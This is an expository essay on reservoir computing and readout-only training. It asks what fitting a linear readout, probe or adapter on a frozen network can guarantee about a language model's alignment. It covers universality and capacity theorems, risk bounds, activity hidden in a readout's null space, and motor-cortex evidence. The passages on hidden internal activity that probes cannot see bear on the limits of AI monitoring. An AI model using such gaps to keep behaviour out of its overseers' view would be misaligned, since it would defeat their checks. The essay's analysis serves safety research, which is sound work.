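# What training only the readout layer can guarantee about a model's behavior

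## The fixed network, the trained readout and the question of guarantees

Reservoir computing is a machine-learning method in which an input signal drives a fixed dynamical system, the reservoir. Training adjusts only the readout, a simple output layer that converts the reservoir's activity into an answer. Most reservoirs are large random neural networks simulated on a computer, but some are physical. According to *Echoes of the Past* (Ortega and Rossmannek, 2025), the first physical reservoir was a bucket of water, in which sound made ripples on the surface and a trained readout used the ripples as its input.

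The same division of labor has become common with large pretrained models. An engineer leaves the network's own weights unchanged, which makes it a frozen model, and trains something small on top of it or inside it. The untrained part, whether a random network, a pretrained model or a bucket, is called the substrate. Leaving it untrained clearly reduces cost. It is much less clear how much of the system's behavior the trained part controls, and so whether training it can guarantee that the whole system behaves as intended.

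### Two origins of one design

Recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another and so carry traces of earlier inputs, were hard to train around 2000. Gradient methods were slow and could settle on poor solutions, and sometimes they did not converge at all, because a small change of weights can abruptly alter a network's dynamics, as Lukoševičius (2012), in *A Practical Guide to Applying Echo State Networks*, recounts. Jaeger (2001), in *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, got around the problem by leaving the recurrent part untrained. In an echo state network the internal connections and the input connections receive random values and keep them. At each time step the state, meaning the vector of internal activity at that moment, changes by a fixed rule:

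x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

Here x is the state, u the input and f the fixed map. In Jaeger's networks f multiplies the old state and the input by random matrices, adds the results and squashes each entry with an S-shaped function. The readout is a weighted sum of the state's entries,

y(t) = W x(t)

and training touches only W. (Jaeger often passes the sum through the squashing function as well.) An early demonstration used 100 units with 95 percent of the possible internal connections set to zero. The input was a sine wave, and the target was half its seventh power, a wave with flat stretches and sharp peaks. Each unit responded to the sine with its own distorted version of it, and after fitting on 200 time steps a weighted combination of the distortions matched the target with a mean squared error of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ in the test.

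Maass, Natschläger and Markram reached the same design from neuroscience in *Real-Time Computing Without Stable States* (2002). They illustrate it with a liquid into which someone drops pebbles. The liquid has a single resting state, but its surface at any moment carries information about which pebbles fell and when. Their liquid state machine replaces the liquid with a simulated circuit of spiking neurons and adds a memoryless readout. The readout receives only the circuit's present state, so that state must contain anything about the past that the answer requires. For this to work, different input histories must leave the circuit in clearly different states (separation), and the readout must be flexible enough to turn those states into the target outputs (approximation). Several readouts can use one circuit at once, each for its own task.

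*Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) traces the method's forerunners to neural models of the 1990s and dates its common name, reservoir computing, to 2007. Jaeger and Haas (2004, *Harnessing nonlinearity*) had already improved accuracy on a benchmark of chaotic time-series prediction by a factor of 2,400 over earlier techniques.

### Fitting the readout

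The standard recipe generates a large random reservoir, runs it on the training input while recording the states, fits W by linear regression and then runs the result on new input. For the fitting step, let the columns of a matrix X hold the recorded states and the columns of Y the desired outputs. Ridge regression, which Lukoševičius recommends as the default, chooses the W that minimizes

‖Y − WX‖² + β‖W‖²

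The first term is the squared error. The second penalizes large weights, and β sets how much. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives the answer in closed form, with I the identity matrix:

W = Y Xᵀ (X Xᵀ + βI)⁻¹

With one state variable and one output, this simplifies to w = Σxy / (Σx² + β). The penalty shrinks the weight toward zero, most strongly when the state variable stays small throughout training, so that Σx² is small compared with β. This helps because large weights usually mean that the readout amplifies tiny differences among state variables. Lukoševičius warns that such a readout is very sensitive to any departure from the training conditions, especially when the network receives its own output as the next input.

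For any positive β, the formula gives the unique W that scores best on the objective, so the result does not depend on luck in training. This guarantee covers only the recorded states and their targets, so any other claim about the system's behavior needs a further argument.

### Forgetting and feedback

A readout fitted on one run is of little use on the next unless the same inputs bring the reservoir to the same states. A driven reservoir meets this condition if it has the echo state property, meaning that the effect of its starting state fades and its state depends only on the input history. Jaeger gives a one-neuron example, x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + u(t)). With zero input, this neuron settles near 0.96 or −0.96 depending on where it began, so the property fails. With inputs between 3 and 4, any two starting points converge and the property holds. The property therefore depends on both the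 reservoir and the range of inputs, and a guarantee for one range may not hold for another.

Fading memory is the related property that inputs matter less to the present output the older they are. In the system x(t+1) = x(t)/2 + u(t), an input ten steps older than the latest one has about a thousandth of its effect on the state. Many writers use "echo state property" and "fading memory" interchangeably, but Ortega and Rossmannek distinguish them. In their definitions, the echo state property means that each infinite input history is compatible with exactly one sequence of states. Fading memory means that this sequence varies continuously with the input history, under a notion of closeness that gives less weight to the remote past. If the space of state sequences is compact (for ordinary networks, roughly, if the states stay within closed bounds), the echo state property implies fading memory.

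Both definitions take the input as given from outside. That is open-loop operation: a network receives each hour's temperature reading and forecasts the next one, and the forecast has no effect on the weather. In closed-loop operation the output comes back as input, so the forecaster works from its own forecasts. Substituting the readout into the state equation gives

x(t+1) = f(x(t), W x(t))

When the output is fed back into the reservoir, the readout weights W become part of the dynamics. Training only the readout therefore still creates a new dynamical system, and the echo state property of the driven reservoir does not make that system stable, as Singh and colleagues point out. Training normally feeds back the correct outputs, a practice known as teacher forcing, so the network's own errors enter the loop only after training ends.

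### A frozen language model in the same terms

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) divides a transformer, the usual kind of language model, into three parts. An embedding turns tokens (words or pieces of words) into vectors, a stack of layers transforms the vectors, and an unembedding matrix U maps the final vector h at the last token to one score per possible next token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, so p = softmax(Uh). Zhong and Andreas observe that reservoir computing corresponds to training only U on a random network.

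| Role | Echo state network | Frozen language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | activity of the reservoir's units | hidden activations at the current token |
| Readout | W | U, or an added output head on the same activations |
| Feedback | y(t) returned as input | sampled token appended to the text |

In *Reservoir Computing as a Language Model*, Köster and Uchida (2025) trained only the readout of fixed random reservoirs, with up to 2,600 units, to predict the next character of Shakespeare. The best reservoir reached a test loss of 2.01, against 1.67 for a fully trained transformer with about as many trainable weights. On average, the reservoir was as uncertain as a choice among 7.5 equally likely characters, and the transformer as a choice among 5.3. The ridge formula does not apply to softmax probabilities, so they used gradient descent, but the loss is still convex in the readout's weights,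 so it has no bad local minima.

A pretrained model differs from such a reservoir in that its features are learned, and this matters for guarantees. When Zhong and Andreas trained only U on small random transformers, accuracy reached 92.3 percent on recognizing balanced parentheses but only 27.3 percent on ten-digit addition and 17.7 percent on looking up a value in a list. Training the input embeddings as well brought all three to 100 percent. Random features are sometimes enough. In *Frozen in Time* (2025), a time-series transformer whose encoder layers were all random and frozen matched the fully trained baseline and slightly beat it on two datasets. Still, learned features usually give a readout far more useful information, though they also include whatever else the earlier training put there, wanted or not.

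A transformer's memory also works differently. *B'MOJO* (Zancato, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) explains that a transformer keeps an exact record of everything inside its context window and completely loses what slides out, whereas state space models such as Mamba have only fading memory. A finite window formally satisfies the echo state property, since anything old enough drops out, but this helps little in practice. Nothing inside the window forces older tokens to count less, and many conversations end before their first sentence has left it, so an instruction near the start can act at full strength thousands of tokens later. The transformer also stores vectors for every token in the window, while U receives a single vector.

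An echo state network feeds back its real-valued output, but a language model feeds back only one token sampled from p. A small error in the readout often has no effect on which token is sampled, but occasionally it changes the token, and all the later text continues from there. Claims about the loop therefore have to be probabilistic, unless the system always picks the top-scoring token.

Finally, pretraining fitted U and the layers below it together, so the activations already suit the original readout. The original readout's success is therefore weak evidence that a new target, such as whether a statement is true, can be read as easily from the same activations.

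### How far each intervention reaches

The least intrusive addition to a frozen model is a linear probe, a linear classifier or regressor that predicts some property from the model's activations. Alain and Bengio introduced probes in 2016 to examine the intermediate layers of deep networks, according to Coil and Cheney's *What Makes Freezing Layers in Deep Neural Networks Effective?*. Adding or removing a probe leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so it can affect behavior only through a person or program that acts on its reading.

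An output head sets or reweights a model's outputs. On a frozen image classifier it has no further effect, because the label for one picture does not influence the activations for the next. When a language model generates text, however, each chosen token becomes part of the next input. A similar head on that model therefore changes its later internal states, though only through the tokens, even while the weights stay frozen.

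An adapter is a small set of trained weights inside the frozen network. The common low-rank kind, LoRA, adds the product BA of two thin trained matrices to a frozen weight matrix M. A steering vector, a fixed direction added to the activations during use, also acts inside the network. Either one changes the map f, at least in that later layers receive different inputs, and can produce states that the original network would never have reached. States recorded beforehand then no longer describe the system, so a theorem that assumes fixed states no longer applies to it.

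### Three questions in "reliably aligned"

An aligned system behaves as the people responsible for it intend. Calling it reliably aligned makes several claims at once, and evidence for one may not establish the others.

The readout can express the wanted behavior only if there is some W for which Wx gives the right output. If two situations call for different responses but leave the substrate in the same state, no readout can separate them, however much data it trains on. Maass and colleagues proved a very general positive result under idealized conditions, but it concerns whole classes of liquids and readouts and does not show that any particular circuit can express the behavior.

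In one of Zhong and Andreas's tasks, the model had to add two numbers modulo 199. With only the readout U trained, it got 47.9 percent of the training examples right and 0.4 percent of the held-out ones, where guessing would score 0.5 percent. The readout had memorized about half of its training examples and learned nothing about addition that carried over to new inputs.

*Does it hold when the system runs on its own output?* A language model normally runs on its own output when it writes text, unlike a probe or an image classifier. Singh and colleagues tested a standard echo state network on the Lorenz system, a classic model of chaos, over 1,000 steps. Its normalized error was about 0.0007 when it received the true inputs and about 3.7 when it received its own predictions, on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1. Some divergence is unavoidable in a chaotic system, however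 good the readout is. But chaos in the target can't explain why a network Jaeger trained on a repeating melody drifted off the tune once it ran on its own output, even though its training error was zero to machine precision.

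## What a linear readout can and cannot compute from fixed states

A linear readout can fail to compute a target for two reasons. The target may not be a weighted sum of the state's entries, or it may depend on a difference between inputs that the state no longer preserves.

The exclusive-or of two binary inputs is a small example of both. Each input is coded as 1 or −1, and the target is 1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they match.

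| x₁ | x₂ | Target | Product x₁x₂ | Sum x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |

Suppose first that the state is the pair (x₁, x₂), so the readout is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Its outputs on the first and last rows sum to 2b, as do its outputs on the two middle rows. The corresponding targets sum to −2 and 2, so no weights work. Even getting the signs right is impossible, because b would have to be both negative and positive. The least-squares fit sets every weight to zero, so its output doesn't depend on the input. If the substrate also supplies the product x₁x₂ as a third entry, a weight of −1 on that entry solves the task exactly.

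Now suppose the state holds only the sum, s. The two middle rows share the state 0, so every readout must give them the same output. The curved readout 1 − s²/2 still computes exclusive-or exactly. But no readout can compute x₁, because the target is 1 for one of those rows and −1 for the other.

A reservoir can also merge different input histories into one state by forgetting earlier inputs. *Driven criticality links universal computation and optimal representations* (Roig, Muñoz and Morales, 2026) studies random networks in which a gain ρ multiplies the recurrent connections. At ρ = 0 the state depends only on the last input, so all histories that end in the same input share one state. With a small positive gain, their states differ only slightly.

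A linear readout needs large weights to produce clearly different outputs from nearly identical states. In the system x(t+1) = x(t)/2 + u(t), changing an input from 0 to 1 moves the state by about a millionth if that input came twenty steps before the latest one. A readout needs a weight of about a million to turn that into a difference of 1 in the output, and with that weight, changing the latest input by 1 moves the output by a million. In general, if two states are a distance d apart, a readout with weight matrix W gives outputs at most ‖W‖d apart, so any limit on the size of the weights also limits how much the outputs can differ.

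### Three kinds of universality

A family of systems is universal for a class of targets if, for every target and every tolerance, some member comes within that tolerance of the target. A family of reservoir systems needs a nonlinear step, in the reservoir or the readout, to be universal. In a linear reservoir, each entry of the state is a weighted sum of past inputs, and a linear readout only adds such sums, so it cannot multiply two past inputs. *ParalESN* (2026), which proposes a reservoir with a linear recurrence, therefore uses a nonlinear readout. In *Reservoir Computing Universality With Stochastic Inputs*, Gonon and Ortega (2018) proved that linear reservoirs are universal with polynomial or neural-network readouts, and that echo state networks, whose units are nonlinear, are universal with linear readouts.

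Such theorems can sound as if they vindicate readout-only training, but much depends on what the engineer may choose after learning the target. Yasumoto and Tanaka (2024), in *Universality of reservoir systems with recurrent neural networks*, sort the results into three kinds:

- *Weak universality:* the engineer may choose a new reservoir for each target, along with its readout.
- *Random reservoirs:* chance sets the internal weights, and the theorem bounds the expected error or the error with some probability.
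- *Strong universality:* one reservoir serves a whole class of targets, and only the readout changes from target to target.

All three describe open-loop operation; universality with feedback needs its own theorems.

The best-known result is of the weak kind. In *Echo state networks are universal*, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2018) proved that an echo state network with a linear readout can uniformly approximate any target with fading memory, provided the inputs stay within fixed bounds. Uniformly means that one error bound holds for every permitted input at every time. Their proof first approximates the target by a system whose update is linear in the state, with coefficients that are polynomials in the input. It then uses the approximation theorem for ordinary neural networks to approximate that system's update rule. Because the internal weights depend on the target as much as the readout does,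 the theorem gives little support to the practice of fixing the network first and training only W.

Two refinements change the conditions but still establish only the weak kind of universality. *Fading memory echo state networks are universal* (2020) adds that the approximating network can itself have the echo state and fading memory properties. Gonon and Ortega allow unbounded random inputs and drop the requirement that the target have fading memory. But they measure the error as an average over an input process fixed in advance, so errors on rare inputs can be large even when the average is small.

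*Approximation Bounds for Random Neural Networks and Reservoir Systems* (Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2020) covers random reservoirs, which are closer to what practitioners use. It proves that, if the target is regular enough, the internal weights can be drawn from a generic distribution that does not depend on the target, and it bounds the expected error in terms of the number of neurons and a few adjustable settings. This bound does not guarantee a small error for any particular draw. If the expected error is 0.01, as many as one draw in ten could have an error of 0.1 or more.

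### One reservoir for a whole class of targets

Strong universality is most relevant to readout-only training because the reservoir is fixed before the target is chosen. Yasumoto and Tanaka proved a uniform version, in which a single error bound covers every target in the class.

The targets are systems with an internal state, x(t) = g(x(t−1), u(t)). The inputs and states stay within fixed bounds, and the number of state variables is known. Each component of g must belong to the Barron class. Roughly, its Fourier transform, weighted by frequency, must have a total size of at most some constant M, which limits rapid oscillation. If the input history has no beginning, the targets must also be contracting, meaning that two copies started in different states converge under the same input, at a rate that holds for the whole class. Under these assumptions, for any tolerance ε, there is one recurrent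 network that can approximate every target in the class to within ε on every permitted input sequence, with only the linear readout changing between targets.

The proof constructs this network. An ordinary neural network whose size is proportional to N can approximate each g with an error of order 1/√N. Rounding its weights to a fine grid adds a little error and leaves only finitely many possible networks. Yasumoto and Tanaka combine all of these in one huge reservoir, each running on its own state. For a given target, the readout passes on the output of the best network and gives the others a weight of zero.

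Errors carry over from one step to the next, but if every target multiplies differences between states by at most L < 1 at each step, the accumulated error stays below 1/(1−L) times the one-step error. For L = 0.9, this bound is ten times the one-step error. The last stage chains copies of the construction together so that the state depends only on a finite number of recent inputs, which guarantees the echo state property.

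The theorem holds because the reservoir already contains a near-copy of every system in the target class, and the readout in this proof only has to select one. These include near-copies of systems the engineer does not want, which other readout settings would select.

For targets that contract at every step, Yasumoto and Tanaka's bound on the number of hidden units grows as N^(48N + 5) with one state variable and one input. At N = 10 this is 10^485, while the error is still about a third of its value at N = 1. They conclude that their reservoirs are "too large to be practical" and present the result as an existence theorem. An earlier construction, which stores the terms of a polynomial expansion in past inputs, does better on a class of targets that both methods cover. Its error shrinks geometrically with N, and its state has on the order of N^N variables.

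Yasumoto and Tanaka also say that universality concerns representation. It does not establish that training will find the right readout, though they expect this to be straightforward for a linear readout, or that the trained system will do well on inputs outside the training set. Their construction shows how much these questions can differ. With J components of one output each, a readout that may only select one component has a pseudo-dimension, a standard measure of how flexibly a class of functions can fit data, of at most about log₂ J, or 20 for a million components. If the weights are free, the upper bound is J itself, a million. Ordinary ridge regression leaves the weights free, so the smaller bound does not apply to it.

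Practical reservoirs are far smaller, and some are much better than others. Roig and colleagues extended to discrete time a criterion that earlier work had proved for continuous time. A fixed reservoir with a polynomial readout, which is a linear readout on the state's entries and their products, as in the exclusive-or example, can approximate every continuous target if and only if it has neighborhood separation. This means that for any two different input sequences, the reservoir maps all sequences close enough to the first and all sequences close enough to the second to separate regions of its state space, where closeness gives more weight to recent inputs. The theorem puts no limit on the degree of the polynomial, so the reservoir can stay the same size while the readout grows.

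To find out when a real network comes near this condition, Roig and colleagues drove a random network of 2,000 units with a signal from the Lorenz system and varied the recurrent gain. They tracked the driven network's largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a tiny difference between two states grows (if positive) or shrinks (if negative) under the same input. Separation peaked where the exponent was just below zero. At low gain, the effects of past inputs faded too fast, and the states from neighboring groups of inputs overlapped. At high gain, the network either stretched and folded its states until unrelated input histories produced similar states, or pushed its units to their extremes, where they barely responded to the input.

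The largest test error across three tasks (predicting the next value, recovering a past one and computing a fading average) was also lowest in this narrow window, and a linear readout was enough for all three. This is good evidence about one network and one kind of signal. Separation was measured at finite resolution, so the measurement cannot establish the exact property in the theorem. The exponent also depends on the input, so a network tuned on one signal may fall outside the window on another.

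### The capacity of a finite state

Universality theorems let something grow without limit, either the reservoir or the degree of the readout. For a linear readout on a state of fixed size, a counting theorem says how much is available. It uses a score for each target z, the information processing capacity:

C(z) = 1 − min_w ⟨(z − wᵀx)²⟩ / ⟨z²⟩

The angle brackets denote an average over time, and w is the readout's weight vector. The capacity is 1 if some linear readout reproduces the target exactly and 0 if none does better than a constant output of zero.

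Suppose the inputs are independent draws from one distribution and the data are unlimited. The capacities for any set of orthogonal targets, meaning that the product of any two has mean zero, add up to at most N, the number of linearly independent state variables. If the reservoir has fading memory, the capacities for a complete set of orthogonal targets add up to exactly N.

The bound has a short geometric proof. We can replace the state variables with N orthogonal combinations e₁, …, e_N, each with mean square 1, without changing what a linear readout can produce. For a target z with mean square 1, the capacity is the sum of ⟨eᵢz⟩² over i, which is the squared length of the target's projection onto the space of possible outputs. When we add the capacities of many orthogonal targets, each eᵢ contributes at most 1, because the squared projections of a unit vector onto perpendicular directions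 cannot add up to more than its squared length. The total is therefore at most N.

In the exclusive-or example with random inputs, the state (x₁, x₂) has a capacity of 1 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and 0 for their product. Adding the product as a third entry raises the total capacity from 2 to 3.

A fading-memory reservoir with 100 independent units has a total capacity of 100, whatever its internal weights. Suppose the inputs are random signs, 1 or −1, and the task is to compute the product of each pair of the last 20 inputs. There are 190 such products, all orthogonal, so their average capacity cannot exceed 100/190, or about 0.53, and at least 47 percent of their variance is left unexplained on average. If the reservoir must also reproduce each of the last 20 inputs exactly, only 80 units of capacity remain, and the maximum average capacity for the products falls to 0.42. The 20 inputs have more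 than a million subsets, each with its own product, and the reservoir can compute at most 100 of these products exactly.

Changing the internal weights can shift capacity between remembering old inputs and computing nonlinear functions of recent ones, but cannot raise the total. Training the readout changes none of these capacities, because capacity is defined using the best possible readout weights w. Text violates the assumption of independent inputs, but a related rank limit on a language model's output scores does not require that assumption.

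In *Asymptotic evaluation of the information processing capacity in reservoir computing*, Saito (2025) simulated a 100-unit echo state network with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The network easily recovered a recent input, but its estimated capacity for computing a 15th-degree polynomial of an older input was almost 0.

Saito showed that the average capacity measured on T time steps differs from the true value by an amount of order 1/T. On training data, chance correlations inflate the measurement. For example, regressing pure noise on 100 variables over 1,000 steps typically explains about 10 percent of the noise's variance. A readout can therefore appear to partly fit a target during training even when its state cannot express that target at all.

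The character-prediction experiment by Köster and Uchida gives some idea of how much a linear readout limits prediction in practice. Their text had 9 million characters with 59 distinct symbols, and each prediction used the previous 32 characters. They compared a plain reservoir, a transformer, and a reservoir with an attention-enhanced readout, each at five sizes from about 15,000 to 155,000 trained weights. In the attention-enhanced readout, a small trained network recomputes the output weights from each state, so the map from state to output is nonlinear and the capacity bound no longer applies.

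| Best model of each design | Reservoir units | Lowest test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir, linear readout | 2,600 | 2.01 |
| Reservoir, attention-enhanced readout | 160 | 1.73 |
| Transformer, fully trained | none | 1.67 |

The attention-enhanced readout closed about four fifths of the gap between the plain reservoir and the transformer, with a similar number of trained weights and a far smaller reservoir. At this scale, most of the plain reservoir's deficit therefore seems to come from the linear readout rather than the random states. The generated text also supports this. Köster and Uchida measured what share of its distinct seven- and eight-character strings also occurred in the test text. The plain reservoir had the lowest share, and the attention-enhanced one was about level with the transformer.

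Models with the same number of trained weights can still differ in total size. A 2,600-unit reservoir has a recurrent matrix with almost 6.8 million fixed entries. Köster and Uchida found that the reservoirs trained and ran much faster, but they left out the time spent computing the reservoir itself, assuming that fast physical hardware would do that part.

### From the training run to new inputs

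Even when the state can express the target, a readout fitted on one recorded run may do badly on the next. Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2020), in *Risk Bounds for Reservoir Computing*, point out that universality theorems "give no control" over this, and they prove bounds that do. They define the risk R(H) of a system H as its expected loss on new data from the same source, and its empirical risk R̂ₙ(H) as its average loss over n training steps. Their theorem limits the largest gap between the two across a whole class of systems. With probability at least 1 − δ,

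|R̂ₙ(H) − R(H)| ≤ B(n, δ) for every H in the class

In the favorable cases, B shrinks about as fast as √(log n / n). The bound holds for every system in the class at once, so it also holds for whichever one training selects. A version for echo state networks with random internal weights requires those weights to be independent of the data.

The theorem makes substantial assumptions about the inputs and targets. Both must be stationary, meaning their statistics don't change over time. Each value must be a fixed function of independent random shocks up to that moment, a structure known as a causal Bernoulli shift, and the influence of old shocks must fade. Many standard models of economic and financial series meet these conditions, and the theorem doesn't require knowing the exact distribution. Every reservoir in the class must also bring any two states closer together at each step, so that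 the new distance is at most r times the old one, where r is below 1. The states must stay bounded, the readout's weights must stay below a fixed size, and the loss must not change too steeply with the output.

The amount of data needed depends heavily on how quickly the influence of past shocks fades. If the influence of shocks τ steps old falls only as τ^(−α), the bound shrinks as n^(−1/(2 + 1/α)). For some long-memory series that the theorem covers, α = 0.1, so the exponent is −1/12 and halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as much data. Under the weaker assumptions about fading, the main part of the bound also grows in proportion to 1/δ, so it is ten times as large at 99 percent confidence (δ = 0.01) as at 90 percent (δ = 0.1).

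The risk is an average, so it can be small even when the system fails seriously on some inputs. A system with a loss of 1 on one input in a thousand and no loss on the others has a risk of 0.001. The theorem also assumes stationarity, so it does not cover inputs that change after training, such as when a new group of users arrives or an adversary searches for the failures. It also does not cover a readout whose output returns as input, because changing W then changes the input process.

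The contraction requirement also conflicts with the regime in which Roig and colleagues found the best performance, where the Lyapunov exponent is close to zero. A network that contracts by a factor r at every step has an exponent of at most log r, so r must be close to 1 for the exponent to be close to zero. The constants in the risk bound contain the factor 1/(1 − r), which grows without limit as r approaches 1. The bound is therefore either very loose or unavailable for the reservoirs that separate input histories best.

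## Internal activity that the readout does not see

A readout turns a state with many entries into a few outputs, so the state can usually change in many ways without changing the output. For a readout matrix W and a state x, any change v with Wv = 0 leaves the output the same, because W(x + v) = Wx. These changes form the readout's null space. For a state with d entries and k outputs, the null space has at least d − k dimensions, and exactly d − k when no output is a weighted sum of the others.

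With two state variables and the readout y = x₁ + x₂, the null space contains every change that adds to x₁ exactly what it subtracts from x₂. The states (0.5, 0.5), (3, −2) and (100, −99) all give an output of 1. Someone who watches only the output cannot tell that x₁ is 200 times larger in the third state than in the first.

In larger systems, the null space can have almost as many dimensions as the state space. In *Biological neurons act as generalization filters in reservoir computing*, Sumi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2022) read two outputs from 60 cultured rat neurons, which leaves at least 58 dimensions in the null space. A linear probe with one output on 4,096 activations leaves 4,095. But a language model's unembedding U usually has more outputs than the state has entries, so its null space may contain only the zero vector.

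Training determines where the null space lies. The ridge formula from the first section can also be written as

W = Y (XᵀX + βI)⁻¹ Xᵀ

In this form, each row of W is a weighted sum of the recorded states, so a direction perpendicular to every recorded state gets a weight of zero. If an unfamiliar input adds activity in such a direction, that activity does not change the output, however strong it is.

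### Hidden variables over time

A change in internal activity that does not affect the output now may still affect it a step later. Control theory addresses this with the concept of observability, which Rudolf Kalman introduced around 1960. A system is observable if its inputs and outputs over some stretch of time determine its starting state. A linear system x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) with d state variables and readout y(t) = Wx(t) is observable exactly when the matrix made by stacking W, WA, WA², …, WA^(d−1) has rank d.

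Suppose the readout is y = x₁ and the hidden variable x₂ grows by 10 percent a step, so x₂(t+1) = 1.1x₂(t). If x₁(t+1) = x₁(t)/2 + x₂(t), the system is observable because x₂ affects the output one step later. Replacing x₂(t) with an input u(t) in the equation for x₁ makes the system unobservable. Starting from 0.001, x₂ then reaches about 14 after 100 steps without affecting the output.

Even in an observable system, behavioral tests alone can't single out one set of internal variables. Kumar, Frank and Bouchard (2024) note in *Identifying Feedforward and Feedback Controllable Subspaces of Neural Population Dynamics* that any invertible change of coordinates, with matching changes to A, B and the readout, gives a system that responds to inputs in the same way.

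A hidden variable can also diverge because something is holding the output steady. The motion that remains inside a system while the input keeps the output at its target is called the zero dynamics. Consider

x₁(t+1) = x₂(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = x₂(t)/2 − u(t)

with output y = x₁ and a target of zero. Left alone, with u = 0, this system settles down, since x₂ halves at every step. To keep the output at zero, a controller must choose u(t) = −x₂(t). The second equation then becomes x₂(t+1) = 1.5x₂(t). From a starting value of 0.01, x₂ passes 33 after 20 steps while the output stays exactly on target.

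This system has the echo state property. When two copies receive the same inputs, the difference between their x₂ values halves at each step. The divergence is possible only because the controller computes the input from the state, so the input grows with the state. In open loop, with external inputs between −1 and 1, x₂ ends up between −2 and 2 wherever it began.

The same reasoning applies to any fixed reservoir with the echo state property whose states stay bounded. Two copies driven by the same input converge in every direction, including those in the readout's null space. Activity in the null space may still be large and complicated, but the input history determines it completely.

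When the property fails, a reservoir can have a hidden memory, as with Jaeger's neuron x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + u(t)). Once this neuron has settled on one side of zero, it stays there while the inputs remain between −0.5 and 0.5. Four steps with an input of 1 are enough to move it from negative to positive, and it then stays positive until a strong negative input arrives. If the readout gives this neuron a weight of zero, two copies of the reservoir can produce identical outputs for thousands of steps while the neuron is positive in one and negative in the other. If the neuron was positive throughout training, the recorded data contain no information about how the rest of the network behaves when it is negative.

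Researchers have to measure whether a physical substrate has the echo state property. *Optogenetically enhanced physical reservoir computing with in vitro neural networks* describes a test in which a neuronal culture received the same input sequence three times. One representative neuron initially fired at different times across the trials, then synchronized with the input. A system with the echo state property should converge in this way, but convergence in one neuron is weak evidence about the others.

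### How unseen activity comes to affect behavior

Activity in a readout's null space is harmless if it affects only other directions in that null space, but often it affects something else. Another readout of the same circuit may depend on it. For example, a probe's output on a language model can stay constant while the next-token scores change.

The substrate's own connections act on the whole state, so the update f(x, u) also depends on the part of x that the readout does not use. A difference in that part at one step can therefore change the output at the next. Feeding the output back as input adds another path. According to *Computational Aspects of Feedback in Neural Circuits*, feedback from a few trained neurons lets a circuit keep persistent internal states, which fading memory rules out. The paper also reports that some networks with feedback produce a steady output while their internal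 activity is chaotic.

A later input can also expose hidden activity. Let the output be x₁ again, with x₁(t+1) = u(t)x₂(t). As long as u is zero, the output is zero regardless of x₂, so x₂ can't be detected by a test that uses only that input. The first time u equals 1, the next output equals the current value of x₂. In nonlinear systems like this one, observability depends on the inputs, so even a long record of good behavior on one set of inputs may not predict behavior on another.

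### Preparing a movement without making it

Brains provide evidence that a lot of activity can have little effect on an output at first and still shape it later. Areas of motor cortex that drive the muscles become active well before a movement starts, but the muscles hardly respond. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, studied this in monkeys that could see where to reach but had to wait for a signal before moving. They recorded from primary motor cortex and from dorsal premotor cortex, which projects to it, and treated muscle activity as a readout of the neural population. During the delay, changes in the activity of different neurons canceled out at this readout. For instance, if two neurons excite a muscle equally, one can speed up as much as the other slows down without affecting the muscle. They also found that the same mechanism largely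 explained why preparatory activity is weaker in primary motor cortex than in dorsal premotor cortex.

The hidden activity seems to set the starting point for the movement. *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* compared self-initiated, cued, and fast, almost automatic reaches by monkeys. For a given reach direction, a similar preparatory state preceded the movement activity in all three, though by only a few tens of milliseconds in the fast reaches. Churchland, in *Motor Networks*, extends the idea beyond preparation to inputs that can alter motor cortex without changing its current output and so make a later output easier, for instance when an animal corrects a movement or strings several together.

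In a commentary with the same title as the 2014 paper, Lebedev (2017) argued that the earlier paper's model appears to contradict some previous results, and described the standard alternative, in which delay activity is a weaker version of movement activity that stays below a threshold. A threshold makes the readout nonlinear, and it hides activity only until the activity is strong enough to cross it, whereas activity in a null space stays hidden however strong it becomes.

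Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, found evidence against the null-space account in an area that controls smooth eye movements. Preparatory changes in firing rate there predicted the coming movement. They propose that the area's output sets a gain, which is how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion. While the animal looks at a stationary target, there is no motion to amplify, so a rising gain has no visible effect. This is close to the product u(t)x₂(t) above, with visual motion as u. The null space is therefore probably one of several ways brains keep preparation from causing movement.

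A circuit can prepare movements well without confining preparatory activity to the null space. In the model of *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, the control objective did not penalize premature movement, and early in preparation enough activity left the null space to make the simulated hand drift. Adding a penalty for such movement produced networks that prepared quickly while keeping this activity in the null space.

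### Readouts that go stale

So far we have assumed that the substrate is a fixed map f. A network stored on a computer can keep the same weights indefinitely, but living tissue keeps changing after the readout is fitted, so a given state may come to represent something different from what it represented during fitting.

Short experiments show little sign of this. Sumi and colleagues grew neurons in four connected squares, stimulated them with light and trained readouts with ridge regression. Mean accuracy was about 75 percent on three light patterns and 82.5 percent on the spoken words "zero" and "one". The cultures retained usable information about an input for roughly a second. But the 20 spoken-word stimuli came 15 seconds apart, so training and testing took about five minutes in total. Each culture's score is also based on only six test stimuli, and the scores ranged from 17 to 100 percent.

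In *From Neural Activity to Computation*, Iannello, Ciampi and colleagues (2025) stimulated three cultures with ten electrical patterns shaped like the digits on a clock display. They recorded the responses through a grid of 4,096 electrodes and trained a linear classifier on them. They then tested the first day's classifier in two sessions on later days and compared it with classifiers fitted to each session's own data.

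| Session | Classifier from Day 1 | Classifier fitted that day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | – | 74% |
| Day 2 | 46% | 72% |
| Day 3 | 37% | 69% |

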